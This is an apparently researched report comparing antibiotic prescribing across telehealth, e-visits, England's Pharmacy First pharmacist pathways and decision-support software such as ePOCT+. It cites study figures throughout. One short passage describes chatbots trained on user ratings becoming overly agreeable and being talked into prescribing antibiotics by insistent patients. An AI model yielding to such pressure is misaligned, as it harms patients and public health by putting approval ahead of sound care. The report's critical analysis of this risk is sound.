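Refusing an antibiotic also takes a little longer. *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (I.M. Matters, 2018) reports a study by Martinez's team of 13,438 visits for respiratory infections on a direct-to-consumer service. Visits averaged 6.6 minutes when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, 7.5 minutes when the doctor prescribed nothing and 8.0 minutes when the doctor prescribed another drug. After adjustment for other differences, visits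 with no prescription were about 20 seconds longer than those with an antibiotic, and visits with another drug were just over a minute longer. For a doctor who sees 30 such patients a day, 20 seconds each adds up to ten minutes, which seems too little to explain much overprescribing.

A company can also keep most of its good ratings while prescribing far fewer antibiotics. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) studied Included Health, a virtual practice that trains its clinicians in antibiotic stewardship and in explaining a refusal. Several of the researchers worked there. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 14.8% of 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis. Patients gave five stars in 97.7% of visits with an antibiotic and 92.4% of visits with no prescription. One-star ratings were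 rare, but they were more common in visits with no prescription (2.4%) than in visits with an antibiotic (0.1%), which could matter to a clinician whose pay depends on avoiding bad reviews. The study left out sinusitis, so it could not show whether clinicians chose that diagnosis to justify an antibiotic.

These findings support the argument that companies have a commercial reason to approve antibiotic requests. Patients who get the drug are more likely to be satisfied and probably more likely to return, while those who don't may ask for a refund or try a competitor. But none of the studies shows that ratings or profits caused the extra prescriptions. At Cleveland Clinic, doctors who saw more patients did not prescribe antibiotics at a higher rate.

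The incentive could affect software more directly. A company might test two versions of a prescribing chatbot and keep the one with better ratings or more repeat customers. If patients who receive antibiotics are happier, that may be the version that prescribes more, even if nobody at the company intended to overprescribe. Charging the same fee whether or not the patient gets a drug would remove the reward for each approval, but the company would still benefit from satisfying customers. The effect on software is an inference, because the telehealth studies measured human prescribers.

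### Questionnaire visits

In an electronic visit, or e-visit, the patient answers written questions and a clinician replies later. *A Comparison of Care at E-Visits and Physician Office Visits* (Mehrotra, Paone and colleagues, 2013) covers e-visits at four primary care practices in Pittsburgh. Pitt Chronicle's *Patient E-Visits Seem to Offer Accurate Diagnoses but May Spur Overprescribing* (2012) reports 5,165 visits for sinusitis, 9% of them e-visits, and 2,954 for urinary infections, 3% of them e-visits. The doctors had full access to the patient's record and usually replied within a couple of hours.

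Doctors prescribed antibiotics for sinusitis in 99% of e-visits and 94% of office visits, according to the review *Impact of Asynchronous Electronic Communication–Based Visits on Clinical Outcomes*. For urinary infections, they prescribed antibiotics in 99% of e-visits and 49% of office visits, according to a Reuters Health report carried by Fox News.

Doctors ordered a urine test in 8% of the urinary e-visits, compared with 51% of office visits. Office patients who weren't tested were less likely to receive an antibiotic (32%) than those who were (61%), perhaps because the doctor had already found another explanation for the symptoms. Online doctors treated nearly everyone, mostly without a test, even though they had the full record.

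Patients in both groups returned for follow-up equally often, which is some reassurance that illness was not missed. Follow-up rates reveal little about unnecessary prescribing, because a patient given antibiotics without having an infection may also recover and not return. The urinary results also come from only 99 e-visits.

Swedish researchers found no such excess. Entezarjou, Calling and colleagues (2021), in *Antibiotic Prescription Rates After eVisits Versus Office Visits in Primary Care*, compared 3,847 e-visits with 759 office visits at a private health care company:

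| Complaint | Antibiotic after e-visit | Antibiotic after office visit |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 21.2% | 39.7% |
| Cough, cold or flu symptoms | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Painful urination in women | 76.7% | 73.0% |

The Swedish software collected the patient's answers and gave a physician a summary. The physician could exchange messages with the patient, look at a photograph of the throat, order a laboratory test, wait up to 72 hours or book an office visit. Age may account for part of the difference in prescribing, since office patients with coughs and colds averaged 60 years old and e-visit patients 43. But after adjustment for age and diagnosis, office patients with sore throats still had nearly three times the odds of being prescribed an antibiotic.

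A related Swedish study, *Health care utilization following “digi-physical” assessment compared to physical assessment*, found that 16.1% of e-visit patients saw a clinician in person within 48 hours of the first visit, compared with 3.2% of patients whose first visit was in the office. Over the rest of the first two weeks, the two groups had in-person visits at almost the same rate. A service without clinics would have to send patients elsewhere for these early visits and could not be sure that they went.

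Shah, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Characteristics of an Emergency Department-led Asynchronous Care Platform*, reviewed 343 visits to a questionnaire-based service at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. The software highlighted warning signs such as fever and flank pain, and a clinician reviewed every request before prescribing. The service moved 18 visits (5.2%) to a higher level of care. Although 157 visits were for urinary complaints, the researchers found no laboratory tests ordered through the service.

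Five patients received a different diagnosis within a week. Two had been diagnosed with a bladder infection but turned out to have a yeast infection, which antibiotics do not treat. The five account for 1.5% of all visits, but about 7% of the 68 patients who had a follow-up visit in the health system. The true rate of wrong diagnoses is unknown because patients who recovered or went elsewhere had no second diagnosis in the data.

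### Why the findings differ

Reviews have not found a consistent difference in antibiotic prescribing between telehealth as a whole and in-person care. *Outpatient antibiotic prescribing for common infections via telemedicine versus face-to-face visits* combined four studies of ear infections and found more prescribing by telemedicine. Of eight studies of virtual care in *Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care*, four found antibiotic rates similar to or lower than those for in-person care, and one found a higher rate.

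Much of the favorable evidence comes from practices that also see patients in person. Gao, Magin and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Tract Infection in Telehealth*, studied 2,392 Australian doctors training in general practice, who held most of their telehealth consultations by phone. The trainees prescribed antibiotics for 20% of respiratory infections by telehealth and 31% in person. After adjustment, they prescribed less often by telehealth for sore throats, colds and ear infections, but there was no difference for bronchitis or sinusitis.

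Patient selection may still explain part of such results. One American study reduced this problem by having clinicians assess each patient both in person and through an e-visit. MDedge's *E-visits less likely to generate antibiotic prescriptions for common ailments* reported from a 2017 conference that when only one of the two assessments led to an antibiotic, it was the office visit in 73% of cases. An office examination can apparently lead to an antibiotic prescription as well as prevent one.

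The most plausible explanation is that prescribing depends more on the organization providing the visit than on whether the visit is online. Doctors in an ordinary practice know many of their patients and can arrange a test or an examination, while a stand-alone company may have only one visit in which to satisfy a patient it doesn't know. AI software sold directly to patients would be more like the stand-alone companies. Software used within a health system could share the advantages of an ordinary practice if it can book examinations.

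### Sore throats with and without a test

Most sore throats in adults are viral, so even a fairly good symptom rule can lead to mostly unnecessary prescriptions. Suppose 10,000 adults with sore throats use an automated service and 10% have a bacterial infection. The service's symptom rule catches 80% of the bacterial infections and wrongly flags 30% of the other patients. The service prescribes antibiotics to 800 people with a bacterial infection and 2,700 without one. Of these 3,500 prescriptions, 77% are unnecessary. The remaining 200 people with a bacterial infection get no antibiotic.

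The share of antibiotic courses that go to people with a bacterial infection is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of patients with a bacterial infection, *s* is the share of those infections that the rule catches, and *f* is the share of other patients it wrongly flags. Here that is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or 23%. If 30% of the patients had bacterial infections, the share would be 53% with the same rule. A rule that worked well in a clinic with many bacterial cases could therefore perform badly in an app that attracts people with colds.

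A rapid test looks for streptococcus, the main bacterial cause, on a throat swab and gives a result within minutes. Suppose the test detects 85% of the infections and wrongly gives a positive result in 5% of other patients, and that its errors are unrelated to the rule's errors. The service could test only the patients flagged by the rule, or everyone:

| | Symptom rule only | Rule, then test for flagged patients | Test for everyone |
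|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Antibiotic courses | 3,500 | 815 | 1,300 |
| Unnecessary courses | 2,700 (77%) | 135 (17%) | 450 (35%) |
| Bacterial infections without an antibiotic | 200 | 320 | 150 |

Adding a test for flagged patients prevents 95% of the unnecessary courses but leaves another 120 bacterial infections untreated. Most bacterial sore throats clear up without antibiotics, but a few lead to complications, so the service would have to tell patients when to return. Testing everyone misses fewer infections but needs almost three times as many tests and produces more unnecessary courses.

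A physician who reads only the same symptom answers cannot reproduce this improvement, because the answers do not contain enough information. The physician could apply a stricter rule, but would then miss more bacterial infections. For sore throats, blocking antibiotics until a test is positive could prevent more unnecessary prescriptions than a quick review of every request, but getting the test done is difficult. *Antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory infections*, a study of a national telehealth company, explains that its doctors could order laboratory tests but could not perform a rapid test during the visit.

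### Other ways unreviewed prescribing could cause harm

Patients could learn which answers lead to an antibiotic. A cough makes a streptococcal infection less likely, so someone refused after reporting one could start again and leave it out. The telehealth studies did not measure this behavior, so its frequency is unknown. In the sore-throat example, 6,300 people without a bacterial infection are initially refused. If 20% of them changed their answers and passed, the software would issue another 1,260 unnecessary courses. Requiring the rapid test would cut that number to about 63. In Sweden, a physician could question the patient about an implausible answer.

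Software might also choose broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria and therefore favor resistance in more of them. An uncertain prescriber may choose one to cover more possible infections. Evidence that online doctors do this is weaker than evidence that some prescribe antibiotics too often. Mehrotra and colleagues found that e-visit and office doctors were equally likely to choose a drug that guidelines recommend. In Sweden, e-visit doctors chose recommended drugs for coughs and urinary symptoms more often than office doctors did. Software's use of broad-spectrum drugs would depend on its formulary and rules, and a narrow formulary could largely prevent overuse.

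A serious illness can look like a minor one in a questionnaire. A severe sore throat may come from an abscess beside the tonsil, and a cough from pneumonia. In the Swedish data, doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 0.7% of e-visits for sore throat or respiratory symptoms and 2.3% of office visits. The e-visit patients were younger and probably healthier, which may explain the lower rate, but doctors could also have missed cases. An antibiotic issued without review could increase the danger by reassuring a patient who needs an examination, though this is an inference, because none of these studies was designed to measure deaths or other rare harms.

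Antibiotics can also harm a patient who is correctly diagnosed. They can cause allergic reactions, and they kill harmless gut bacteria, which raises the risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhea. These risks are well established, but it is uncertain whether software would miss them more often than a hurried doctor. Software connected to a complete record might be better at detecting a recorded allergy. It could do worse if it relied on a patient who had forgotten a past reaction, or if its rules did not account for a recent *C. difficile* infection.

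Finally, one faulty model can repeat an error across many patients. The national telehealth company had 6,103 physicians and about 3.05 million visits for respiratory infections from January 2019 to October 2021, or around 500 visits per physician, so one physician's bad habit affected only those patients. If one model handled every visit and wrongly prescribed antibiotics in an extra 5%, it would issue about 152,000 additional courses. The 5% is hypothetical, and a real system's error rate would have to be measured. The company could correct the model for everyone at once, but only after noticing the problem, and patients who recover from a viral illness after taking an antibiotic have little reason to report one.

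### The case for software

Physicians also prescribe many antibiotics that patients don't need, at least 28% by CDC's estimate. At Cleveland Clinic, some doctors prescribed antibiotics to almost all their patients with respiratory infections and others to almost none, both online and in person. Patients with the same symptoms could therefore receive different treatment depending on which doctor they saw. Software with fixed rules would at least treat the same answers the same way, and a stewardship team could inspect and change those rules.

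If doctors prescribe antibiotics partly because refusing is unpleasant, software could prescribe fewer than they do. Fatigue at the end of a shift and fear of a bad review do not affect it, and it can explain to every patient why an antibiotic won't help, at almost no extra cost. The Swedish results show that structured questions are compatible with low antibiotic use, although physicians made the final decisions and the system used no machine learning.

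This advantage depends on how the company builds and tests the software. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can make the chatbots agree too readily. A patient who insists that an antibiotic worked last time might get such a chatbot to prescribe it again. Prescribing rules that the conversation cannot override would offer more protection, especially if the company judged new versions by how often they prescribed unnecessary antibiotics or missed infections, rather than by customer ratings.

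## Antibiotics from pharmacists under fixed rules in England

Since January 31, 2024, pharmacists in England have supplied certain antibiotics without a physician's involvement, under a National Health Service (NHS) program called Pharmacy First. Patients can walk into a pharmacy or be referred by a general practitioner (GP), an urgent care service or the NHS 111 helpline. AI makes none of the decisions. The program required the NHS to write rules for when an antibiotic is justified, in enough detail for thousands of pharmacists to apply them, and the NHS published those rules. An outsider can therefore work out what should happen to a particular patient. This isn't possible with Doctronic's Utah agreement, which refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without defining them.

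### Patient group directions

Pharmacists make most of these supplies under a patient group direction, a written instruction that lets named health professionals supply a prescription drug to any patient who fits its criteria, without a prescriber assessing that patient. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 require a direction to set out who qualifies, who does not, the drug, the dose, the length of treatment and when to seek a doctor's advice. A doctor and a pharmacist sign it, and an authorized health body approves it. NHS England's *Community Pharmacy advanced service specification* (2023) lists directions for each condition in the program, along with clinical protocols for some other products.

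A pharmacist using a direction supplies a drug but does not prescribe it. A prescriber may choose another drug or a longer course for an unusual patient, but the pharmacist must refer anyone who falls outside the direction's criteria.

Responsibility is divided similarly. The body that approved the direction is responsible for its content, including any error in the dose. The pharmacist is responsible for deciding whether the patient meets the criteria, and cannot delegate that decision to an assistant. If a pharmacist overlooks signs of a kidney infection, the patient knows who made the decision, and the profession's regulator can discipline that person. Patients would have no equivalent under Utah's plans for unreviewed prescriptions.

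### The seven conditions

The program initially covered seven conditions. The age limits below come from NHS England's *Pharmacy First*, and most of the other rules come from two summaries for GPs: Community Pharmacy Leicestershire & Rutland's *Pharmacy First* (2024) and Community Pharmacy Surrey & Sussex's *GP What can I refer into Pharmacy First* (2024).

| Condition | Ages | Examples of further rules |
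|---|---|---|
| Middle-ear infection | 1 to 17 | Not after three episodes in 6 months or four in 12 |
| Impetigo, a contagious skin infection | 1 and over | No more than four sores or clusters |
| Infected insect bite | 1 and over | Infection present or worsening at least 48 hours after the bite |
| Shingles | 18 and over | Rash began within 72 hours, or up to 7 days for some patients; not in the eye |
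| Sinusitis | 12 and over | Symptoms for at least 10 days but not over 12 weeks |
| Sore throat | 5 and over | Scored from symptoms and appearance |
| Urinary infection | Women 16 to 64 | Counted from three key symptoms |

Shingles is viral, so it is treated with an antiviral drug. The ten-day rule for sinusitis excludes most colds, which usually clear up sooner. Online doctors at Cleveland Clinic had no such rule, and they diagnosed sinusitis in more than a third of virtual visits for respiratory infections. Online pharmacies are not allowed to treat middle-ear infections, which require someone to look into the ear.

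These lists are incomplete. Community Pharmacy Nottinghamshire's *NHS Pharmacy First* (2024) gives only the main exclusions and leaves the pharmacist to consider others during the consultation.

### Urinary infections in women

The pathway written for the program's launch excludes pregnant women, women with a urinary catheter, and women who have had two infections in 6 months or three in 12. Infections in these groups are more likely to be complicated or to need a laboratory test.

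The pharmacist next looks for signs that the infection has reached the kidneys: pain or tenderness in the back under the ribs, shaking chills, a temperature of 37.9°C or more, nausea or vomiting, or new flu-like aches. Any of these calls for an urgent same-day referral. A woman with a weakened immune system, vaginal discharge or a possible sexually transmitted infection also needs a referral, though usually a less urgent one.

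The pharmacist counts how many of three symptoms each remaining patient has: burning pain when urinating, a new need to get up at night to urinate, and cloudy urine.

| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two or three key symptoms, moderate or severe | Offer nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, for three days |
| Two or three key symptoms, mild | Consider pain relief and self-care first |
| One key symptom | Refer to a GP, sexual health clinic or other service |
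| No key symptoms, but others such as urgency or visible blood | Refer |
| No urinary symptoms of either kind | Advice and pain relief |
| Signs of a kidney infection | Urgent referral the same day |
| Signs of life-threatening illness | Emergency department or ambulance |

The direction excludes women whose known kidney function is below a set level, even if they meet the symptom rule, because nitrofurantoin works poorly and is more likely to cause harm when the kidneys do not clear it properly. The pharmacist uses the two-symptom rule in place of a urine test, and some women who meet the rule will not have a bacterial infection.

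### Sore throats and the FeverPAIN score

Patients with signs of a blocked airway (such as drooling or noisy, high-pitched breathing) or severe complications (such as marked dehydration) need emergency care. The pharmacist refers patients with a weakened immune system and those who may have scarlet fever, glandular fever, cancer or an abscess beside the tonsil.

FeverPAIN then gives one point for each of five findings:

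- a fever over 38°C
- pus on the tonsils
- a visit within three days of the first symptoms
- severely inflamed tonsils
- no cough or cold symptoms

Patients who score 0 to 3 get advice, pain relief and instructions on when to seek more help. At 4 or 5, the pharmacist discusses treatment with the patient. Those with severe symptoms may receive an antibiotic immediately, usually five days of phenoxymethylpenicillin, a narrow-spectrum penicillin. Those with milder symptoms should first consider managing without an antibiotic. Patients allergic to penicillin can have clarithromycin instead.

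Patients with a high score may still not have a bacterial infection. NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, estimates that 62% to 65% of patients with 4 or 5 points have streptococcus, compared with 13% to 18% of those with 0 or 1. More than a third of antibiotic courses given strictly by the score could therefore go to patients without streptococcus, and the proportion would rise if more patients had viral illnesses. Pharmacies in Wales can add a rapid throat-swab test, but the English pathway relies on the score.

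### How often pharmacists supply antibiotics

English pharmacies held 2,339,908 consultations for the seven conditions between April 2024 and March 2025, according to Pharmacy Magazine's *Supply of antimicrobial most common outcome for Pharmacy First consultations*. The government press release *£340 million pharmacy boost brings faster care to the high street* reports more than 3.3 million from March 2025 to February 2026, up 43% on the previous 12 months.

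Between 45% and 85% of consultations ended with an antimicrobial (an antibiotic or a drug such as the antiviral for shingles), depending on the condition, according to the *ESPAUR report 2024 to 2025*, the UK Health Security Agency's annual review of antibiotic use and resistance in England. The trade magazine Independent Community Pharmacist reports that sore throat was the most common condition, with 806,491 consultations, and that 65% of these patients received an antibiotic, which works out to about 524,000 courses.

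If pharmacists followed the pathway, at least 65% of the patients counted must have scored 4 or 5. This seems high for people walking in with sore throats. One likely reason is that staff turn away milder cases before a formal consultation begins. Pharmacists might also score generously, because whether tonsils are "severely" inflamed is a matter of judgment and the same pharmacist also decides on the drug. Having a second clinician score a random sample of patients, without seeing the first score, would help distinguish between these explanations.

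UKHSA's summary does not divide the remaining consultations into those that ended with advice and those that ended with a referral. *Pathway to Access UTI Management (PATH-UTI)*, an Australian study of pharmacists treating urinary infections, reports referrals separately. Of 18,143 consultations, 92.6% led to an antibiotic and 6.9% to a referral to a GP or emergency department, including a few patients who received both. Only 1.2% ended with neither. The Australian antibiotic rate is higher than the rate for any condition in England, and the two countries use different protocols, so the study cannot be used to estimate England's referral rate.

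*NHS Pharmacy First service* (Al Jundi and Elshenawy, 2026) gives the most favorable assessment of drug choice. It uses records from practices that cover about 40% of England's population. In those records, 92.4% of antibiotics belonged to WHO's "Access" group, which carries a lower risk of promoting resistance, compared with the paper's national figure of 64.1%. The paper also reports that all prescribing matched NICE's first choices.

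These results show that a narrow formulary works, because the directions allow pharmacists few other drugs. They are weak evidence of whether the patients needed an antibiotic at all, since a patient with a viral sore throat who receives phenoxymethylpenicillin counts as a success on both measures. Al Jundi and Elshenawy conclude that pharmacists can deliver safe supply at scale, but did not measure side effects, missed diagnoses or recovery.

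### The effect on total antibiotic use

Pharmacy First accounted for 4% of antibiotics in primary care in 2024, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy First*. The program supplied 5.4% of the primary care total for the drugs it uses, while GPs supplied more than 80%, according to Chemist+Druggist's *Pharmacy First*.

In the national statistics, antibiotic use in "other community" settings, which exclude GPs and dentists, was 43.8% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Pharmacy First made up 34.5% of the 2024 amount, which equals about 50% of the category's 2019 total. All other use in the category fell by about 6%, so the program more than explains the increase.

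Total antibiotic use in England was 2% lower in 2024 than in 2019. Antibiotics supplied by pharmacies may mostly have replaced GP prescriptions rather than added to them. Pharmacies dispensed more than 1.2 million antimicrobial items in the first 11 months of Pharmacy First, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy First data included in AMR report for first time*. UKHSA reports that GPs' antibiotic items fell by over 1.2 million in 2024–25. The similar figures suggest substitution, but they cover different periods, and stewardship training for GPs may also have reduced their prescribing.

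Whether the program adds antibiotic courses depends on what its patients would otherwise have done. Suppose *N* patients consult a pharmacist and a share *a* receive an antibiotic. If a share *d* would otherwise have seen a GP, and the GP would have given an antibiotic to a share *g* of those, the program adds *N*(*a* − *dg*) courses. For sore throats, *N* is 806,491 and *a* is 0.65. If 80% of these patients would have seen a GP, and GPs would have given antibiotics to 65% of those, the program added about 105,000 courses in a year. It would have added none if GPs had given antibiotics to 81%. The values of *d* and *g* are hypothetical and cannot be calculated from the national totals.

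UKHSA's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025*, released in November 2026, reports that NHS antibiotic use fell by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025. Pharmacy First therefore did not prevent a substantial decline, but use might have fallen further without it. The release also revises some 2024 figures, so subtracting the earlier 2% from the 10.7% would not give the change in a single year.

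### The argument over stewardship

The stewardship objection to Pharmacy First is that it makes antibiotics easier to get for illnesses that often clear up without them. Someone who would have waited out a sore throat rather than book an appointment can now simply visit a pharmacy. Patients may also come to expect an antibiotic the next time if a high share of consultations end with one.

NHS England responds in *Practices referring patients to Pharmacy First for lower acuity minor illnesses* that specialists in antimicrobial resistance helped write the pathways and built in measures to limit resistance. The Company Chemists' Association, which represents large pharmacy chains, defends pharmacists' use of the pathways in *Pharmacy First pharmacists treating their role as antimicrobial stewards*. It reports an antibiotic supply rate of 66% across the six conditions other than shingles, and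 argues that the true rate is lower because pharmacies screen out many patients beforehand. Numark's *CCA*, a trade account of the same analysis, adds that it covered about 117,000 people and that 88% of the antibiotics were first-line treatments.

The point about screening is reasonable, but it also means nobody can calculate the true rate without counting the people who were turned away. The association's members earn money from the program, so its analysis is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be.

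The payment rules are a better argument for the program, because the NHS pays pharmacies for an eligible consultation whether or not they supply a drug. *Medicines issued through Pharmacy First consultations increase by a third* (Pye, 2026) reports £170 million in fees in 2025–26, compared with £8.2 million for the drugs supplied on the clinical pathways. But pharmacies earn the fee only if the patient meets the pathway's entry conditions, so they still have some financial incentive to decide that a patient qualifies.

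Community Pharmacy England also cites the rate of resistance to nitrofurantoin, which was 2.1% in 2023 and 2.2% in 2024. The small change is mildly reassuring, but resistance can take years to develop, and GPs still prescribed most of the country's antibiotics.

Incomplete records make independent checking harder. *OpenSAFELY Pharmacy First* (Kingsley, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) found that by January 2025, only about 36% of the Pharmacy First consultations in GP records included a condition, a medicine or both. A GP may therefore not know that a patient with a persistent infection has already had an antibiotic. *Understanding the Factors Involved in the Development and Early Implementation*, a study of the launch of Pharmacy First, found that pharmacies lacked staff, training time and adequate computer links.

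A national evaluation should help show whether the program adds antibiotic courses. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Pharmacy First evaluation* describes a five-institution study of the program's effects on prescribing, GP visits, emergency and hospital care, cost and fairness. In March 2026, health minister Stephen Kinnock was still describing what the study would assess, according to Parallel Parliament's *Pharmacy* (2026).

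The government has expanded the program. NHS England's *Patients to get quicker treatment for migraines* (2026) announced treatment for acne, migraine, scabies, ear infections and rhinitis at hundreds of pharmacies from autumn. Marshall's *Pharmacy First is growing* (2026) also lists mild skin and soft-tissue infections. Pharmacists with an additional qualification can now prescribe directly, which should reduce referrals for patients who narrowly fail to meet a fixed rule's criteria. This change also gives pharmacists more discretion, so auditors will find it harder to tell a justified exception from an unnecessary antibiotic.

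### What software could apply unaided

Software could check age, sex, how long symptoms have lasted and the number of recent infections, and add up a score without mistakes. With access to patient records, it could also check allergies, kidney function and other drugs the patient takes. Pharmacists already use software to guide and record consultations. Sonar Health's *Pharmacy First user guide* describes one system, in which the pharmacist selects a condition and works through its pathway.

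The urinary pathway would be the easier of the two to automate, because a woman can report all three key symptoms herself. But she may give a wrong answer, or learn which two symptoms to report to get an antibiotic. A pharmacist can ask what she means by "cloudy" and notice if she is shivering or in pain when she moves. In 2024–25, 97% of Pharmacy First consultations took place face to face.

For sore throats, software using FeverPAIN cannot approve an antibiotic on the patient's answers alone. The threshold is four points, and patients can report only the fever, the timing and the absence of a cough or cold, which are worth at most three.

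| Points from the patient's answers | Possible total after looking at the throat | What the throat must show for an antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 to 3 | Nothing it shows can qualify the patient |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | Both pus and severe inflammation |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | At least one of them |

Software could therefore identify some patients who should not get an antibiotic, if it also checked for warning signs. The rest need someone to look at the throat. A photograph might be enough, but software that scored the image would need testing on poor pictures as well as clear ones, and patients would still have to measure their temperature correctly.

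Recognizing serious illness is the hardest part to automate. If the pharmacist is worried, the pathways suggest calculating NEWS2, a score based on breathing, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature. Software can calculate the score, but someone must first suspect it is needed and then take the measurements. A pharmacist who sees the patient in person may notice confusion or labored breathing that the patient did not mention.

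Software could not legally replace the pharmacist, even for the tasks it can do. The regulations allow only listed health professions to use patient group directions, so the law would have to change before an app could supply nitrofurantoin by itself.

NHS England's *Digital vision for antimicrobial stewardship in England* calls for systems that show guidelines and test results during the consultation, and for GP software that requires a coded diagnosis before generating an antibiotic prescription. Under the plan, hospital systems should accurately record antibiotics supplied under patient group directions. The plan also proposes fewer alerts for clinicians and standard reports, for example on patients who receive two or more courses in three months.

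A coded diagnosis would let auditors compare each drug with its stated purpose. The plan draws on interviews and a survey from December 2022 to February 2023, before Pharmacy First began. One in five of the 419 health workers surveyed spent more than five hours on stewardship tasks that software could automate. NHS England did not examine AI because few NHS services were using it for stewardship.

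## Software that advises clinicians on antibiotics

Software can apply rules like those English pharmacists use, or make a statistical prediction, and give a clinician a recommendation to accept or reject. It can advise on whether a patient needs an antibiotic, or on which drug to use once the clinician has decided to treat an infection. Software that is very good at choosing drugs may still do nothing to stop a clinician from prescribing an antibiotic for a cold.

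Most studies of machine learning and language models test only which antibiotic to prescribe. The strongest evidence on whether to prescribe one comes from an older kind of software, a rule-based tablet program called ePOCT+. Researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of sick children in Tanzania and Rwanda, with a clinician making every final decision.

### How ePOCT+ reaches a recommendation

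ePOCT+ guides a nurse or other clinician through a child's visit, as Tan, Kavishe and colleagues explain in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (2023). The clinician enters the child's symptoms and examination findings on a tablet. When the program's rules need a test result, it tells the clinician to get one. It then proposes diagnoses and matching treatments, and the clinician can reject any of them.

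The program can call for a malaria test, a hemoglobin test for anemia, a blood oxygen reading from a clip-on pulse oximeter, and a test of C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver releases during inflammation. CRP tends to rise higher in bacterial infections than in viral ones, so a low result supports withholding an antibiotic, although it cannot rule out a bacterial infection by itself.

As a simplified example of how these results can be combined, suppose a three-year-old has a fever and a cough. A positive malaria test points to an antimalarial drug, and low blood oxygen points to a hospital referral. If the child has neither but might have pneumonia, a high CRP makes an antibiotic more reasonable. If CRP is low, the child can usually go home without an antibiotic, and the clinician tells the parents when to come back.

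The standard guidelines for sick children in many poorer countries, called Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, rely on symptoms and signs alone. The first version of the program added tests to these guidelines. According to *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (2017), every feverish child had the malaria, hemoglobin and oxygen tests, and selected children also had the CRP test. In that closely controlled study, only 11% of children received an antibiotic.

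### The trial in Tanzania

Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 20 primary care facilities to ePOCT+ and 20 to usual care. They randomized whole facilities because the program came with changes to how each facility worked. Over 11 months, they included 44,306 visits by children under 15 with an acute illness. Nurses and clinical officers provided most of the care. Clinical officers have two to three years of clinical training but are not physicians.

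At the ePOCT+ facilities, clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of first visits for an illness, compared with 70.1% at the other facilities. After adjustment, the difference was 46.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35.2 to 57.6). The reduction was largest for coughs and breathing problems and smallest for babies under two months.

About a week after each visit, research assistants asked the family how the child was. The researchers counted a clinical failure if the child had not improved or had gone to the hospital unexpectedly. The failure rate was 3.7% with ePOCT+ and 3.8% with usual care. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the program if they could rule out a 30% relative increase in failures. Their confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 10%, or about three extra failures per 1,000 children.

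The trial is less informative about rare harms. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and 11 in the usual-care group. There were 57 later hospital admissions without a referral in the ePOCT+ group and 50 in the usual-care group. After adjustment, the data were compatible with anything from 23% fewer to 69% more of these admissions under ePOCT+.

Besides the software, the ePOCT+ facilities received the CRP tests and oximeters, visits from mentors every two to three months, and regular messages comparing their antibiotic use with that of other facilities. The usual-care facilities received the same refresher training in the standard guidelines but none of this. The trial therefore shows that the whole package works, but not how much of the effect came from the decision rules.

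Similar programs elsewhere have reduced prescribing less. Tan and colleagues cite studies from Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda that found small reductions or none. They attribute the difference partly to the CRP test and the wider range of illnesses that ePOCT+ covers, but training, local malaria rates and clinicians' willingness to follow advice may also have mattered.

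### Later use in Rwanda

The closest evidence on routine use comes from 32 health centers in western Rwanda. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) describes the introduction of ePOCT+ there in stages, much as a government program would do it. Sixteen centers used ePOCT+ for ten months. The other 16 gave usual care for five months and then adopted ePOCT+. The researchers did not assign the centers at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

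Nurses in Rwanda prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of visits with ePOCT+ and 70.5% with usual care, rates almost the same as those in Tanzania. The rate at the first 16 centers was still 28.3% in the second five months. But these figures cover only visits in which the clinician recorded the treatment in the study software. In both countries, clinicians at the ePOCT+ sites left about a quarter or more of visits unfinished in the software. The researchers therefore also calculated the rates assuming that every child without a recorded treatment received an antibiotic.

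In Tanzania, researchers also sat in on 450 visits and noted what clinicians did. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a review of such programs, reports the study's results. The table compares the measures. The pessimistic figures for Tanzania are calculated from Tan and colleagues' counts.

| Visits included | Antibiotics with ePOCT+ | Antibiotics with usual care |
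|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, treatment recorded | 23.2% | 70.1% |
| Tanzania, all first visits, pessimistic assumption | 42.0% | 72.6% |
| Tanzania, visits with an observer | 37.3% | 76.4% |
| Rwanda, treatment recorded | 24.5% | 70.5% |
| Rwanda, all first visits, pessimistic assumption | 43.3% | 80.0% |

The program probably cut antibiotic prescribing by about half rather than two-thirds. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (2024) reports that observers noted slightly more antibiotics than clinicians had recorded, so some clinicians may have left prescriptions out. Halving antibiotic use would still be a large effect. The observers' records also suggest that clinicians withheld antibiotics that patients didn't need, since prescribing was appropriate in 81.9% of visits with ePOCT+ and 51.4% with usual care.

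The Rwandan results on children's health are less reassuring than the Tanzanian ones. Among all children whose families the researchers reached, 13.7% of those at ePOCT+ centers had a clinical failure, compared with 12.9% at usual-care centers. The adjusted relative increase was 14% (95% confidence interval 2% to 26%), which is within the 30% limit but unlikely to be due to chance alone. Hospital admission rates were 1.94% at ePOCT+ centers and 1.05% at usual-care centers.

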